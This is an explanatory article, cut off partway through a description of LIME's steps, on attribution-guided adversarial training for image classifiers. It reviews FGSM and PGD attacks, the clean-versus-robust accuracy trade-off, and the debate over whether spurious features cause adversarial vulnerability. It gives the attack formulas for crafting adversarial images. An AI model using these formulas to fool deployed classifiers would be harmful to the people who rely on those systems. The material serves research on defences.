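# Attribution-guided adversarial training: using LIME and similar methods to remove spurious features and improve robustness

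## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the meanings of "spurious"

Attribution-guided adversarial training is a group of methods that combine two techniques to make image classifiers harder to fool. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images that an attack has altered to make it err. Attribution methods score how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's answer, and researchers mostly use them to inspect trained models. Attribution-guided methods use these scores during training to find parts of the image that the classifier shouldn't depend on and to reduce that dependence. One such method, LIME-guided refinement, takes its scores from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which hides parts of an image at random and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs.

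### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image and returns one number for each class. The image enters as a list $x$ of pixel values between 0 and 1. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so $x$ has 3,072 entries. The outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ are the *logits*, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

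$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Training also needs a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true class and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. A network that gives the true class a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

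The same calculus yields a gradient with respect to the image. It gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a change would raise the loss and how steep the rise would be. Anyone who has a copy of the network can compute this gradient and use it to look for an *adversarial example*, an altered image $x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies although $\delta$ is small:

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

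The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an attacker with a *perturbation budget* of $\varepsilon$ can change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. A common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation for why small perturbations can have large effects. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$. Adding $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. If each input can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the most harmful choice is $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which changes the score by $\varepsilon n m$. With 3,072 inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, that is about $92m$. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.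 Neural networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear over short distances for the same method to work.

Their attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), puts the argument into practice with a single step:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

FGSM is cheap, since it needs one gradient. It is also crude, because the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only near $x$, and the loss may bend before the step is complete. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

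$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ clips every pixel value back to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Attackers commonly start from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From these results they conjectured that an attacker with access only to gradients was unlikely to do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

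### Adversarial training and its price

The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the permitted change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered images. Each training step attacks a batch of images using the current weights, keeps the original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. No algorithm solves the inner problem exactly, so the choice of attack matters. FGSM approximates the solution in one step. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at larger budgets overfitted to that narrow set of changes and showed no robustness to PGD. FGSM is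 a reasonable substitute for PGD at smaller budgets, where the two attacks give similar results.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the same share after an attack has altered the images, and it means little unless the attack and budget are stated. An adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At a budget of 8/255, the same network had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A weak attack misses adversarial examples that a stronger one finds, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robustness.

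Adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy to 87.3%, from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. Later work has continued to find a similar loss. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer image network, at a range of budgets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The robust accuracies below are for twenty-step PGD at 8/255.

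| Training budget | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95.09% | 0.00% | 75.42% | 0.01% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 20.50% | 69.83% | 5.05% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 28.68% | 66.11% | 10.76% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 36.57% | 61.08% | 15.93% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% | 55.62% | 20.10% |

Even the mildest adversarial training, with a perturbation budget one eighth of that used in testing, raises CIFAR-10 robust accuracy from zero to about 20% and lowers clean accuracy by two points. Beating an undefended network is therefore not much of an achievement, and a new defence has to beat adversarial training at a comparable clean accuracy.

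Larger networks and more data reduce the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy but don't eliminate it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, with undefended models of the same or similar architecture. The defended models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100, though many of the matches were approximate. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

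*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a small artificial problem in which making a classifier robust provably reduces its accuracy. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ further features is a noisy number with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is tiny. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the average. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label moves the mean of this average to $-0.03y$, so its sign is wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift hardly changes $x_1$, whose values are $+1$ and $-1$.

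A classifier that uses $x_1$ alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and his co-authors proved that no classifier can do much better on both clean and attacked inputs. In this problem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\kappa$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\kappa$ against such an attacker, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data does not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the distribution itself.

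Real photographs may be different. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) credits Nakkiran with another explanation, that accuracy falls because the available classifiers are too simple to be both robust and accurate. Some evidence from Mądry and colleagues fits this explanation. Very small networks under PGD training ended up predicting the same class for every input, and larger ones did better. Tsipras and colleagues also found an exception to the trade-off, in that adversarial training could *raise* clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still treats the trade-off as hard to handle in practice.

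### The hope placed in attributions

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature, such as a pixel or a patch of pixels, contributed to one prediction. The scores can be displayed over the image as a heat map of the regions that influenced the classifier's prediction.

A side effect of adversarial training helped motivate the use of attributions in training. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and found that the gradients of robust models matched what people see in the image far better than those of ordinary models. In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) took such findings as a sign that interpretability and robustness reinforce each other. They hypothesised that pushing a model towards sensible attributions would make it more robust, and could be more selective than adversarial training, which they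 described as a brute-force solution.

The observation that robust models have sensible attributions does not imply the hypothesis that models with sensible attributions are robust. Sensible attributions may be an effect of robustness, in which case training a model to produce them would not necessarily make it robust. The hypothesis could still be true, but it needs its own evidence.

### Three meanings of "spurious"

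The usual argument for attribution-guided training is that classifiers depend on spurious features, attackers exploit spurious features, and attributions reveal spurious features, so attributions should be used to remove them. The argument is valid only if "spurious" means the same thing in each premise, which it generally does not.

A spurious feature, in the most familiar sense, is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the cow stands on a beach. Grass predicts the label "cow" in the training photographs but is not part of what makes something a cow. Changing the setting exposes the shortcut, even without an attacker.

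A *non-robust feature* is something else. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $g$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

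$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y \cdot g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. The weak features in the artificial problem of Tsipras et al. are an example. Non-robust features are not accidents of the training set, since they predict the label just as well on new, unattacked data. In a photograph of an animal, they may be part of the animal itself, such as a faint pattern in its fur. They do not account for every adversarial example, however. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use non-robust features.

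A shortcut can therefore be robust, and a non-robust feature can be part of the object itself. A green field that fills half the picture is a shortcut, but an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8/255 cannot turn it into sand. The same attacker can easily reverse the pattern in the cow's fur, even though that pattern is part of the cow. Erasing every background would not make the pattern any harder to reverse.

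Finally, a feature may be called spurious because an algorithm labels it so. Wang and colleagues apply the word to any feature that crosses at least one of three thresholds: a high LIME score, a steep gradient, or a LIME score that varies a great deal when the input changes slightly. These criteria describe the model's behaviour and don't show whether the feature belongs to the object. A cat's face might well have a high LIME score because it is what makes the picture a picture of a cat. Wang and colleagues try to guard against this by consulting a second network, but their procedure still produces only a *flagged feature*, which may or may not be spurious in any other sense.

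Papers often switch between these meanings. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives background, texture and secondary objects as its examples, then names reliance on them as a major cause of both adversarial examples and failures in new settings. Geirhos and colleagues are more cautious, and regard adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. Wang and colleagues first treat brittle features and shortcuts as separate problems, then flag a single set of features meant to cover both.

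*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that they use "spurious" in several senses. Of these papers, 126 objected to correlations that fail to generalise, 104 to irrelevant ones, 80 to harmful ones and 53 to ones that a human would not use, with some papers counted more than once. Only 12 used a causal definition, which is the closest to the word's meaning in statistics. A non-robust feature generalises to new data but is not one a human would use, so whether it counts as spurious depends on the definition. From here on, "spurious feature" means a shortcut such as the grass, and non-robust and flagged features are referred to as such.

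### The test images and LIME-guided refinement

Most of the relevant experiments use the CIFAR datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and cars. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images, at the same size, in 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Guessing at random gives an accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. An attacker can push accuracy below these figures, even to zero, by steering the model towards wrong answers. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, among them noise, blur and fog, at five levels of severity, and random guessing again gives 10%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C does not by itself measure robust accuracy, because no attacker chooses the corruptions.

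These are the datasets on which LIME-guided refinement made its debut. Nayyem, Rakin and Wang (2024), in *Bridging Interpretability and Robustness Using LIME-Guided Model Refinement*, proposed the method that December at the University of South Dakota, and Wang and colleagues presented an extended version, with a theoretical analysis, in January 2026. It starts from an ordinarily trained network and has four parts:

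- LIME scores the features of each image, and the three thresholds turn the scores and gradients into a set of flagged features.
- Feature masking blanks the flagged features in the training images.
- A sensitivity penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the gradient of the output with respect to the flagged features.
- Adversarial training adds the loss on FGSM examples.

After retraining, LIME is applied to the new network, and the cycle repeats until robustness or the attributions stabilize. Both papers report large gains in robust accuracy over a baseline network. But adversarial training produces large gains without LIME, so the relevant comparison is with a network that had adversarial training alone.

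## Do spurious features cause adversarial vulnerability?

LIME-guided refinement depends on the causal claim that the features Wang and colleagues flag and suppress "contribute disproportionately to adversarial vulnerability". Their evidence is that attributions fall on the object more consistently in a robust network than in an ordinary one, but this doesn't show which pixels an attacker exploits. Other researchers have come closer to testing the claim, some by changing which features the training images contain and others by measuring how much robust networks depend on shortcuts.

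### Learning from perturbations alone

The best evidence that attackers exploit features of the data comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class at random and used PGD to find a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class. They then stored the altered image with the target class as its new label. The perturbation's Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2$, was at most 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 pixel values, that is a change of about 0.009 each, or roughly two brightness steps. To a person, the new training set would look like ordinary photographs with random labels.

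Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original test set with the correct labels. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original images and 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, the corresponding networks scored 87.9% and 96.6%. Since the visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels, the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations.

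The perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features, such as the outline of the target animal. Gabriel Goh found that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by changing every label according to a fixed rule, so that all dogs are labelled "frog". The visible dog then predicts the training label perfectly, so a network that relied on it would call real dogs frogs at test time. Accuracy on the unaltered test set was still 43.7% for CIFAR-10 and 64.4% for Restricted ImageNet. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and reported accuracies of 62.0% for the first and 33.4% for the second.

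Adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify ordinary photographs, and networks learn those patterns even when a visible cue competes with them. This is good evidence for non-robust features but provides little evidence about shortcuts, because the perturbations covered the whole image and the experiment did not separate object from background. The patterns that helped on the test set could have been faint textures in the grass or in the cow's fur. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images and describes these features as noise-like when isolated, which gives no reason to expect them mainly in backgrounds.

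A method that works by region can't remove the faint pattern in the cow's fur without removing the cow as well. An attribution method that scores whole patches also can't show whether the network relies on the animal's shape or on the pattern, because the patch containing the fur gets a single score. Ilyas and colleagues argued more generally that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features.

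### Removing non-robust features from the training data

Ilyas and colleagues also tried something closer in spirit to feature masking. They rebuilt the training set so that, as far as possible, only robust features would predict the label. For each training image $x$ they began with an unrelated image from the training set and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to it as it did to $x$:

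$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the activations in the network's last layer before the output. The rebuilt image $x_r$ kept the label of $x$. Anything the robust network ignored came from the unrelated starting image, so it did not predict the label. The control experiment repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with attack budgets measured in Euclidean length.

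| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The third row is encouraging for attribution-guided training. Rebuilding the training images raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% at the smaller budget, with no attack during the final training run. But rebuilding them required an adversarially trained network, and that network did better on all three measures than the one trained on the rebuilt images.

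The gain also nearly disappears under a larger per-pixel attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network trained on rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255. Their adversarially trained network had 83.2% and 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues report that Li, Wang and colleagues had interpreted such a gap as a sign that robust features are not enough to make a network robust (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, 2023).

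Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the non-robust features come back. They used the network trained on the rebuilt images to rebuild the dataset a second time, and the results resembled the control images far more than the robust ones. On their account, robust features contain useful non-robust ones, and the images alone don't determine which features a network will learn from them. This is a problem for feature masking, which edits the images much more crudely. It blanks some patches and leaves every other pixel unchanged, including any non-robust pattern there.

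### Adversarial examples that use no feature of the data

Crawford and colleagues proposed a test to separate adversarial bugs from attacks on non-robust features. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights, assuming that all the copies would learn much the same features. If a perturbation also changes the copies' average output, it has probably altered a feature they share. If it fools only the attacked network, it has exploited a quirk of that network's weights and counts as a bug.

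The score is the distance between the copies' outputs before and after the perturbation, divided by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changes the outputs as much as switching to a real image of the other class typically would. The table gives the share of successful CIFAR-10 attacks that scored below 0.10, meaning they left the shared features almost unchanged.

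| Budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

Two further checks suggest that the distinction is real. Crawford and colleagues designed adversarial examples not to transfer to the copies, then applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% of these examples returned to their correct class, whereas about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's class. A network trained on the non-transferring examples, relabelled as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, learned essentially nothing about real images from the perturbations, scoring only 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones.

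The two LIME papers report results at budgets of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and above. At 0.01, a sizeable share of successful attacks on an ordinary network may be bugs, which no selection of image regions would remove. *Sharpness-aware minimisation*, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, lowered the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the features more robust, since the average per-pixel change needed to alter a feature stayed at 0.013, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

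Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. If feature $i$ overlaps with a target feature by $\epsilon_i$, and an attacker raises feature $i$'s activation by $\delta_i$, the target's activation changes by $\delta_i \epsilon_i$. Each change is tiny, but an attacker can make hundreds of them add up. On ordinary images, most of this interference is small enough for the network to suppress.

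Gorton and Lewis tested this on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 versions with different amounts of superposition and found that vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip at one particular arrangement of features. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. They could not control superposition or measure it directly in ResNet-18, a real image network, so they relied on indirect evidence. A second model, trained to break the network's activations into separate features, did so more accurately when the network was robust. The evidence from toy networks is therefore much stronger than the evidence from real ones.

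Their account also reinterprets the relabelling experiment. The perturbations would teach a new network something useful because they activate overlapping combinations of real, useful features. Even a network that used only core features, with no shortcuts, could be vulnerable if it packed them too tightly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises a further objection to any explanation based on particular features. It reports that robust networks shrink the dimensionality of the whole region of inputs that they recognise as belonging to a class, rather than only ignoring certain features.

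The evidence doesn't settle how much each of these competing explanations contributes to adversarial vulnerability. None of them gives a special role to spurious background features, such as the grass behind a cow.

### How robustness can increase reliance on shortcuts

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) finds that adversarial training often makes networks rely more on shortcuts, and gives a mathematical reason for it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if shortcuts were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

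The model predicts a number $Y$ from a list of features $X$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The true relation is $Y = \langle X, \theta^{\mathrm{opt}}\rangle + W$, where $W$ is noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$. Each feature is either core or spurious. Spurious features have zero weight in $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$. They correlate with the core features but add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known. An attacker may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ to $X$, and training minimises the expected squared error after the attack.

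For one input, let $r = Y - \langle X, \theta\rangle$ be the error before the attack. The attacker can move the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and will move it in whichever direction makes the error worse. The squared error becomes $(|r| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2$. Since $r$ is Gaussian, the average over all inputs has a closed form:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = (1-c_1^2)\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

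$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}})^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}) + \sigma_w^2$$

The quantity $\sigma_\theta$ is the model's ordinary prediction error, and $\|\theta\|_q$ measures how far an attacker can push the prediction. The best choice without an attacker is $\theta^{\mathrm{opt}}$, which ignores the spurious features. When there is an attacker, a different $\theta$ with a smaller $\|\theta\|_q$ can be better, even if its ordinary error is slightly higher.

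A small example shows how spurious features can help robustness. Suppose there is one core feature and a spurious feature that is almost a copy of it. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each, and its predictions will be nearly the same, but its vulnerability to attack may differ.

| Attacker's limit | Exposure $\|\theta\|_q$ | Core feature only | Weight split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
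| Sum of all changes ($\ell_1$) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | Euclidean length of the weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | Sum of absolute weights | 1 | 1 |

Under the first two limits, the attacker has a total budget to divide among the features. If the model uses only core features, the attacker can put the whole budget into them, but if the model spreads its weight over more features, the attacker has to spread the budget too. Under the per-pixel limit, changing one feature doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others, so spreading the weight has no advantage.

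The exception is a spurious feature with a larger scale than the core feature. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on it gives the same prediction, and the exposure under the per-pixel limit falls from 1 to ⅓. Moayeri and colleagues confirmed in numerical experiments that reliance on spurious features under this limit grew with their scale and with the attacker's budget. The field of grass behind the cow is plausibly a large-scale spurious feature.

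The theory is limited because real networks aren't linear and real spurious features often share pixels with core ones, as when an object's own colour is the shortcut. It also describes the ideal result of training with unlimited data.

### Background reliance in trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues then compared 20 adversarially trained image networks with ordinarily trained ones on five benchmarks. The adversarially trained networks were ResNets of two sizes, and each size was trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with five Euclidean budgets and five per-pixel budgets.

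ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto new backgrounds, taken either from another image of the same class or from a random image. The drop in accuracy from the first condition to the second measures how much a network depends on the background. Nine of the ten networks adversarially trained with a Euclidean budget had a larger drop than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained with a per-pixel budget. The larger ResNet trained with the highest Euclidean budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

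In Waterbirds, 95% of the training pictures show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the benchmark measures how much accuracy falls when bird and background don't match. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network for this benchmark. Accuracy fell more for the adversarially trained networks than for the ordinary ones in all ten Euclidean cases and in six of the ten per-pixel cases.

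Two other benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, add noise to different parts of a photograph and compare how much accuracy falls. Networks adversarially trained with larger Euclidean budgets were less sensitive to noise in the object or its core regions, relative to noise in the rest of the picture. Per-pixel training had this effect on RIVAL10 but not on Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the number of classes explains the difference. RIVAL10 has ten classes with very different backgrounds, whereas Salient ImageNet-1M has a thousand, so a much smaller change can make a background resemble that of another class.

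The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, contains household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. Adversarially trained networks are less accurate in general, which could explain all these results. To account for this on ObjectNet, Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy, and the ratio was still lower for the adversarially trained networks. The ratio stayed roughly constant on ImageNet-C, where noise and blur damage object and background alike. So the extra loss appeared only where the usual link between object and setting was broken.

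The pattern is consistent for Euclidean budgets, but five out of ten and six out of ten for per-pixel budgets are about what we would expect if adversarial training made no systematic difference. In some larger networks, per-pixel training even appeared to reduce background reliance, and Moayeri and colleagues acknowledged that their theory doesn't explain this.

In another experiment, a shortcut made ordinary networks more robust. CIFAR-10 images were tinted by adding 0.25 to one colour channel, mostly red for five of the classes and mostly green for the other five. In the strongest version, the tint matched the class group in 19 images out of 20. ResNet-18 networks were trained in the ordinary way and attacked on test images with the same pattern of tints. Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class had higher robust accuracy. The accuracy gap between the strongest and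 weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images.

The scale argument can explain this. The tint narrows ten classes to about five, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of the tint. Moayeri and colleagues say the example is contrived, but they found the same effect with brightness instead of colour and, in nearly all cases, with natural backgrounds on ImageNet-9. If a test set preserves a shortcut, removing the shortcut from the network can lower its robust accuracy.

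These results don't contradict those of Ilyas and colleagues, although Moayeri and colleagues list the Ilyas paper among those that attribute adversarial vulnerability to spurious features. Ilyas and colleagues wrote about non-robust features, while Moayeri and colleagues mostly tested shortcuts. Adversarial training can make a network depend less on non-robust features and more on shortcuts.

### When per-pixel perturbations help

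CIFAR experiments, including those in both LIME papers, normally use per-pixel budgets, the setting where the evidence from Moayeri and colleagues is most mixed. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied this setting more closely in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* and found conditions under which perturbations make a classifier rely *less* on a spurious feature.

Their data have a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two noisy features. The core feature has mean $y\mu_1$. The spurious feature has mean $y\mu_2$ with probability $\zeta$ and $-y\mu_2$ otherwise, so $\zeta = 0.5$ means no correlation with the label and $\zeta = 0.95$ means a severe one. They measure how easy a feature is to classify by its *separability*, $m_n = \mu_n^\top \Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$, which is large when the two classes are far apart relative to the noise. Instead of full adversarial training,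 they fit a linear classifier on clean data, perturb the data against it once, and fit a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature is uncorrelated with the label.

Per-pixel perturbations improved accuracy on this balanced test set across a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was severe, they helped only if the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. If the spurious feature was easier to separate, both per-pixel and Euclidean perturbations could make the classifier worse.

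A rough calculation suggests why. Averaged over the data, the core feature points towards the correct label with strength $\mu_1$ and the spurious one with strength $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$. A per-pixel attack subtracts the same $\varepsilon$ from both, so the weaker signal loses a larger fraction. With $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1$ and $\zeta = 0.7$, the strengths are 1 and 0.4, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 removes 10% of the core signal but 25% of the spurious one. With $\mu_2 = 2$ and $\zeta = 0.95$, the spurious strength is 1.8, and the same attack removes less than 6% of it. A Euclidean attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so it doesn't put the weaker feature at the same disadvantage.

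Wang, Pan and Wang got matching results when they generated new perturbations at every training step. But all their experiments used linear classifiers on artificial data, partly because nobody has a good way to measure separability in real photographs. We therefore can't tell from their theory whether per-pixel adversarial training makes a CIFAR-10 network more or less dependent on backgrounds.

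### Attacking only the flagged pixels

The claim about flagged features has a fairly simple direct test. Take an ordinary network and a set of test images, and flag features exactly as the method does. Then run PGD with the attacker confined to the flagged pixels:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\, m \odot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for pixels that the attacker may change and 0 elsewhere. The next step is to run the same attack on an equal number of randomly chosen pixels, with the same budget and number of steps, and to repeat it for several random choices. If flagged features contribute disproportionately to vulnerability, robust accuracy should be clearly lower when the attacker controls them than when it controls random pixels. If the two accuracies are close, the flagged pixels are little more useful to the attacker than random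 ones.

Some care is necessary to make the comparison fair. LIME scores whole superpixels, so the random pixels should also come in patches of similar size, because scattered pixels may affect a network differently. There is also a risk of circularity, since a steep gradient is one of the reasons for flagging a feature. For a small budget, an attack confined to a set of pixels $M$ raises the loss by about

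$$\varepsilon \sum_{j \in M} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

Pixels chosen for their steep gradients will therefore tend to outperform random ones almost by definition, even if LIME contributed nothing. The experiment should test features flagged by LIME scores separately from those flagged by gradients. Comparing flagged patches on the object with those in the background would also help, since only the background patches are candidates for shortcuts like the grass.

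Nayyem and colleagues came close to running the first half of this test. They give a formula for an FGSM attack restricted to the flagged features, but propose it only as an optional way to make training examples and report no results for it. Wang and colleagues omit the restricted attack from their later version. Neither paper reports a comparison between flagged and random pixels.

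## How LIME scores image regions and flags some as spurious

Comparing flagged pixels with random ones requires an exact rule for which pixels to flag. LIME-guided refinement starts from LIME scores, adds two other measurements, and flags whatever crosses a threshold. LIME is precisely defined, but the step from scores to flags is less so, and in the 2026 paper the formula and the surrounding text describe different rules.

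### From an image to a list of scores

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain a classifier from the outside, using only its inputs and outputs. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, analysed the image version mathematically and set out its default settings. It has six steps:

1. Cut the image into superpixels. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups nearby pixels of similar colour. The cut depends only on the image, so it is the same for every classifier.
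2. Make altered copies of the image, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every superpixel has an even chance of staying visible. LIME fills a hidden superpixel with its own average colour, or with a fixed colour such as black if the user prefers.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record its output for one class.
4. Give each copy a weight, with larger weights for copies that hide fewer superpixels.
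5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the list of visible superpixels. Errors on heavily weighted copies count for more.
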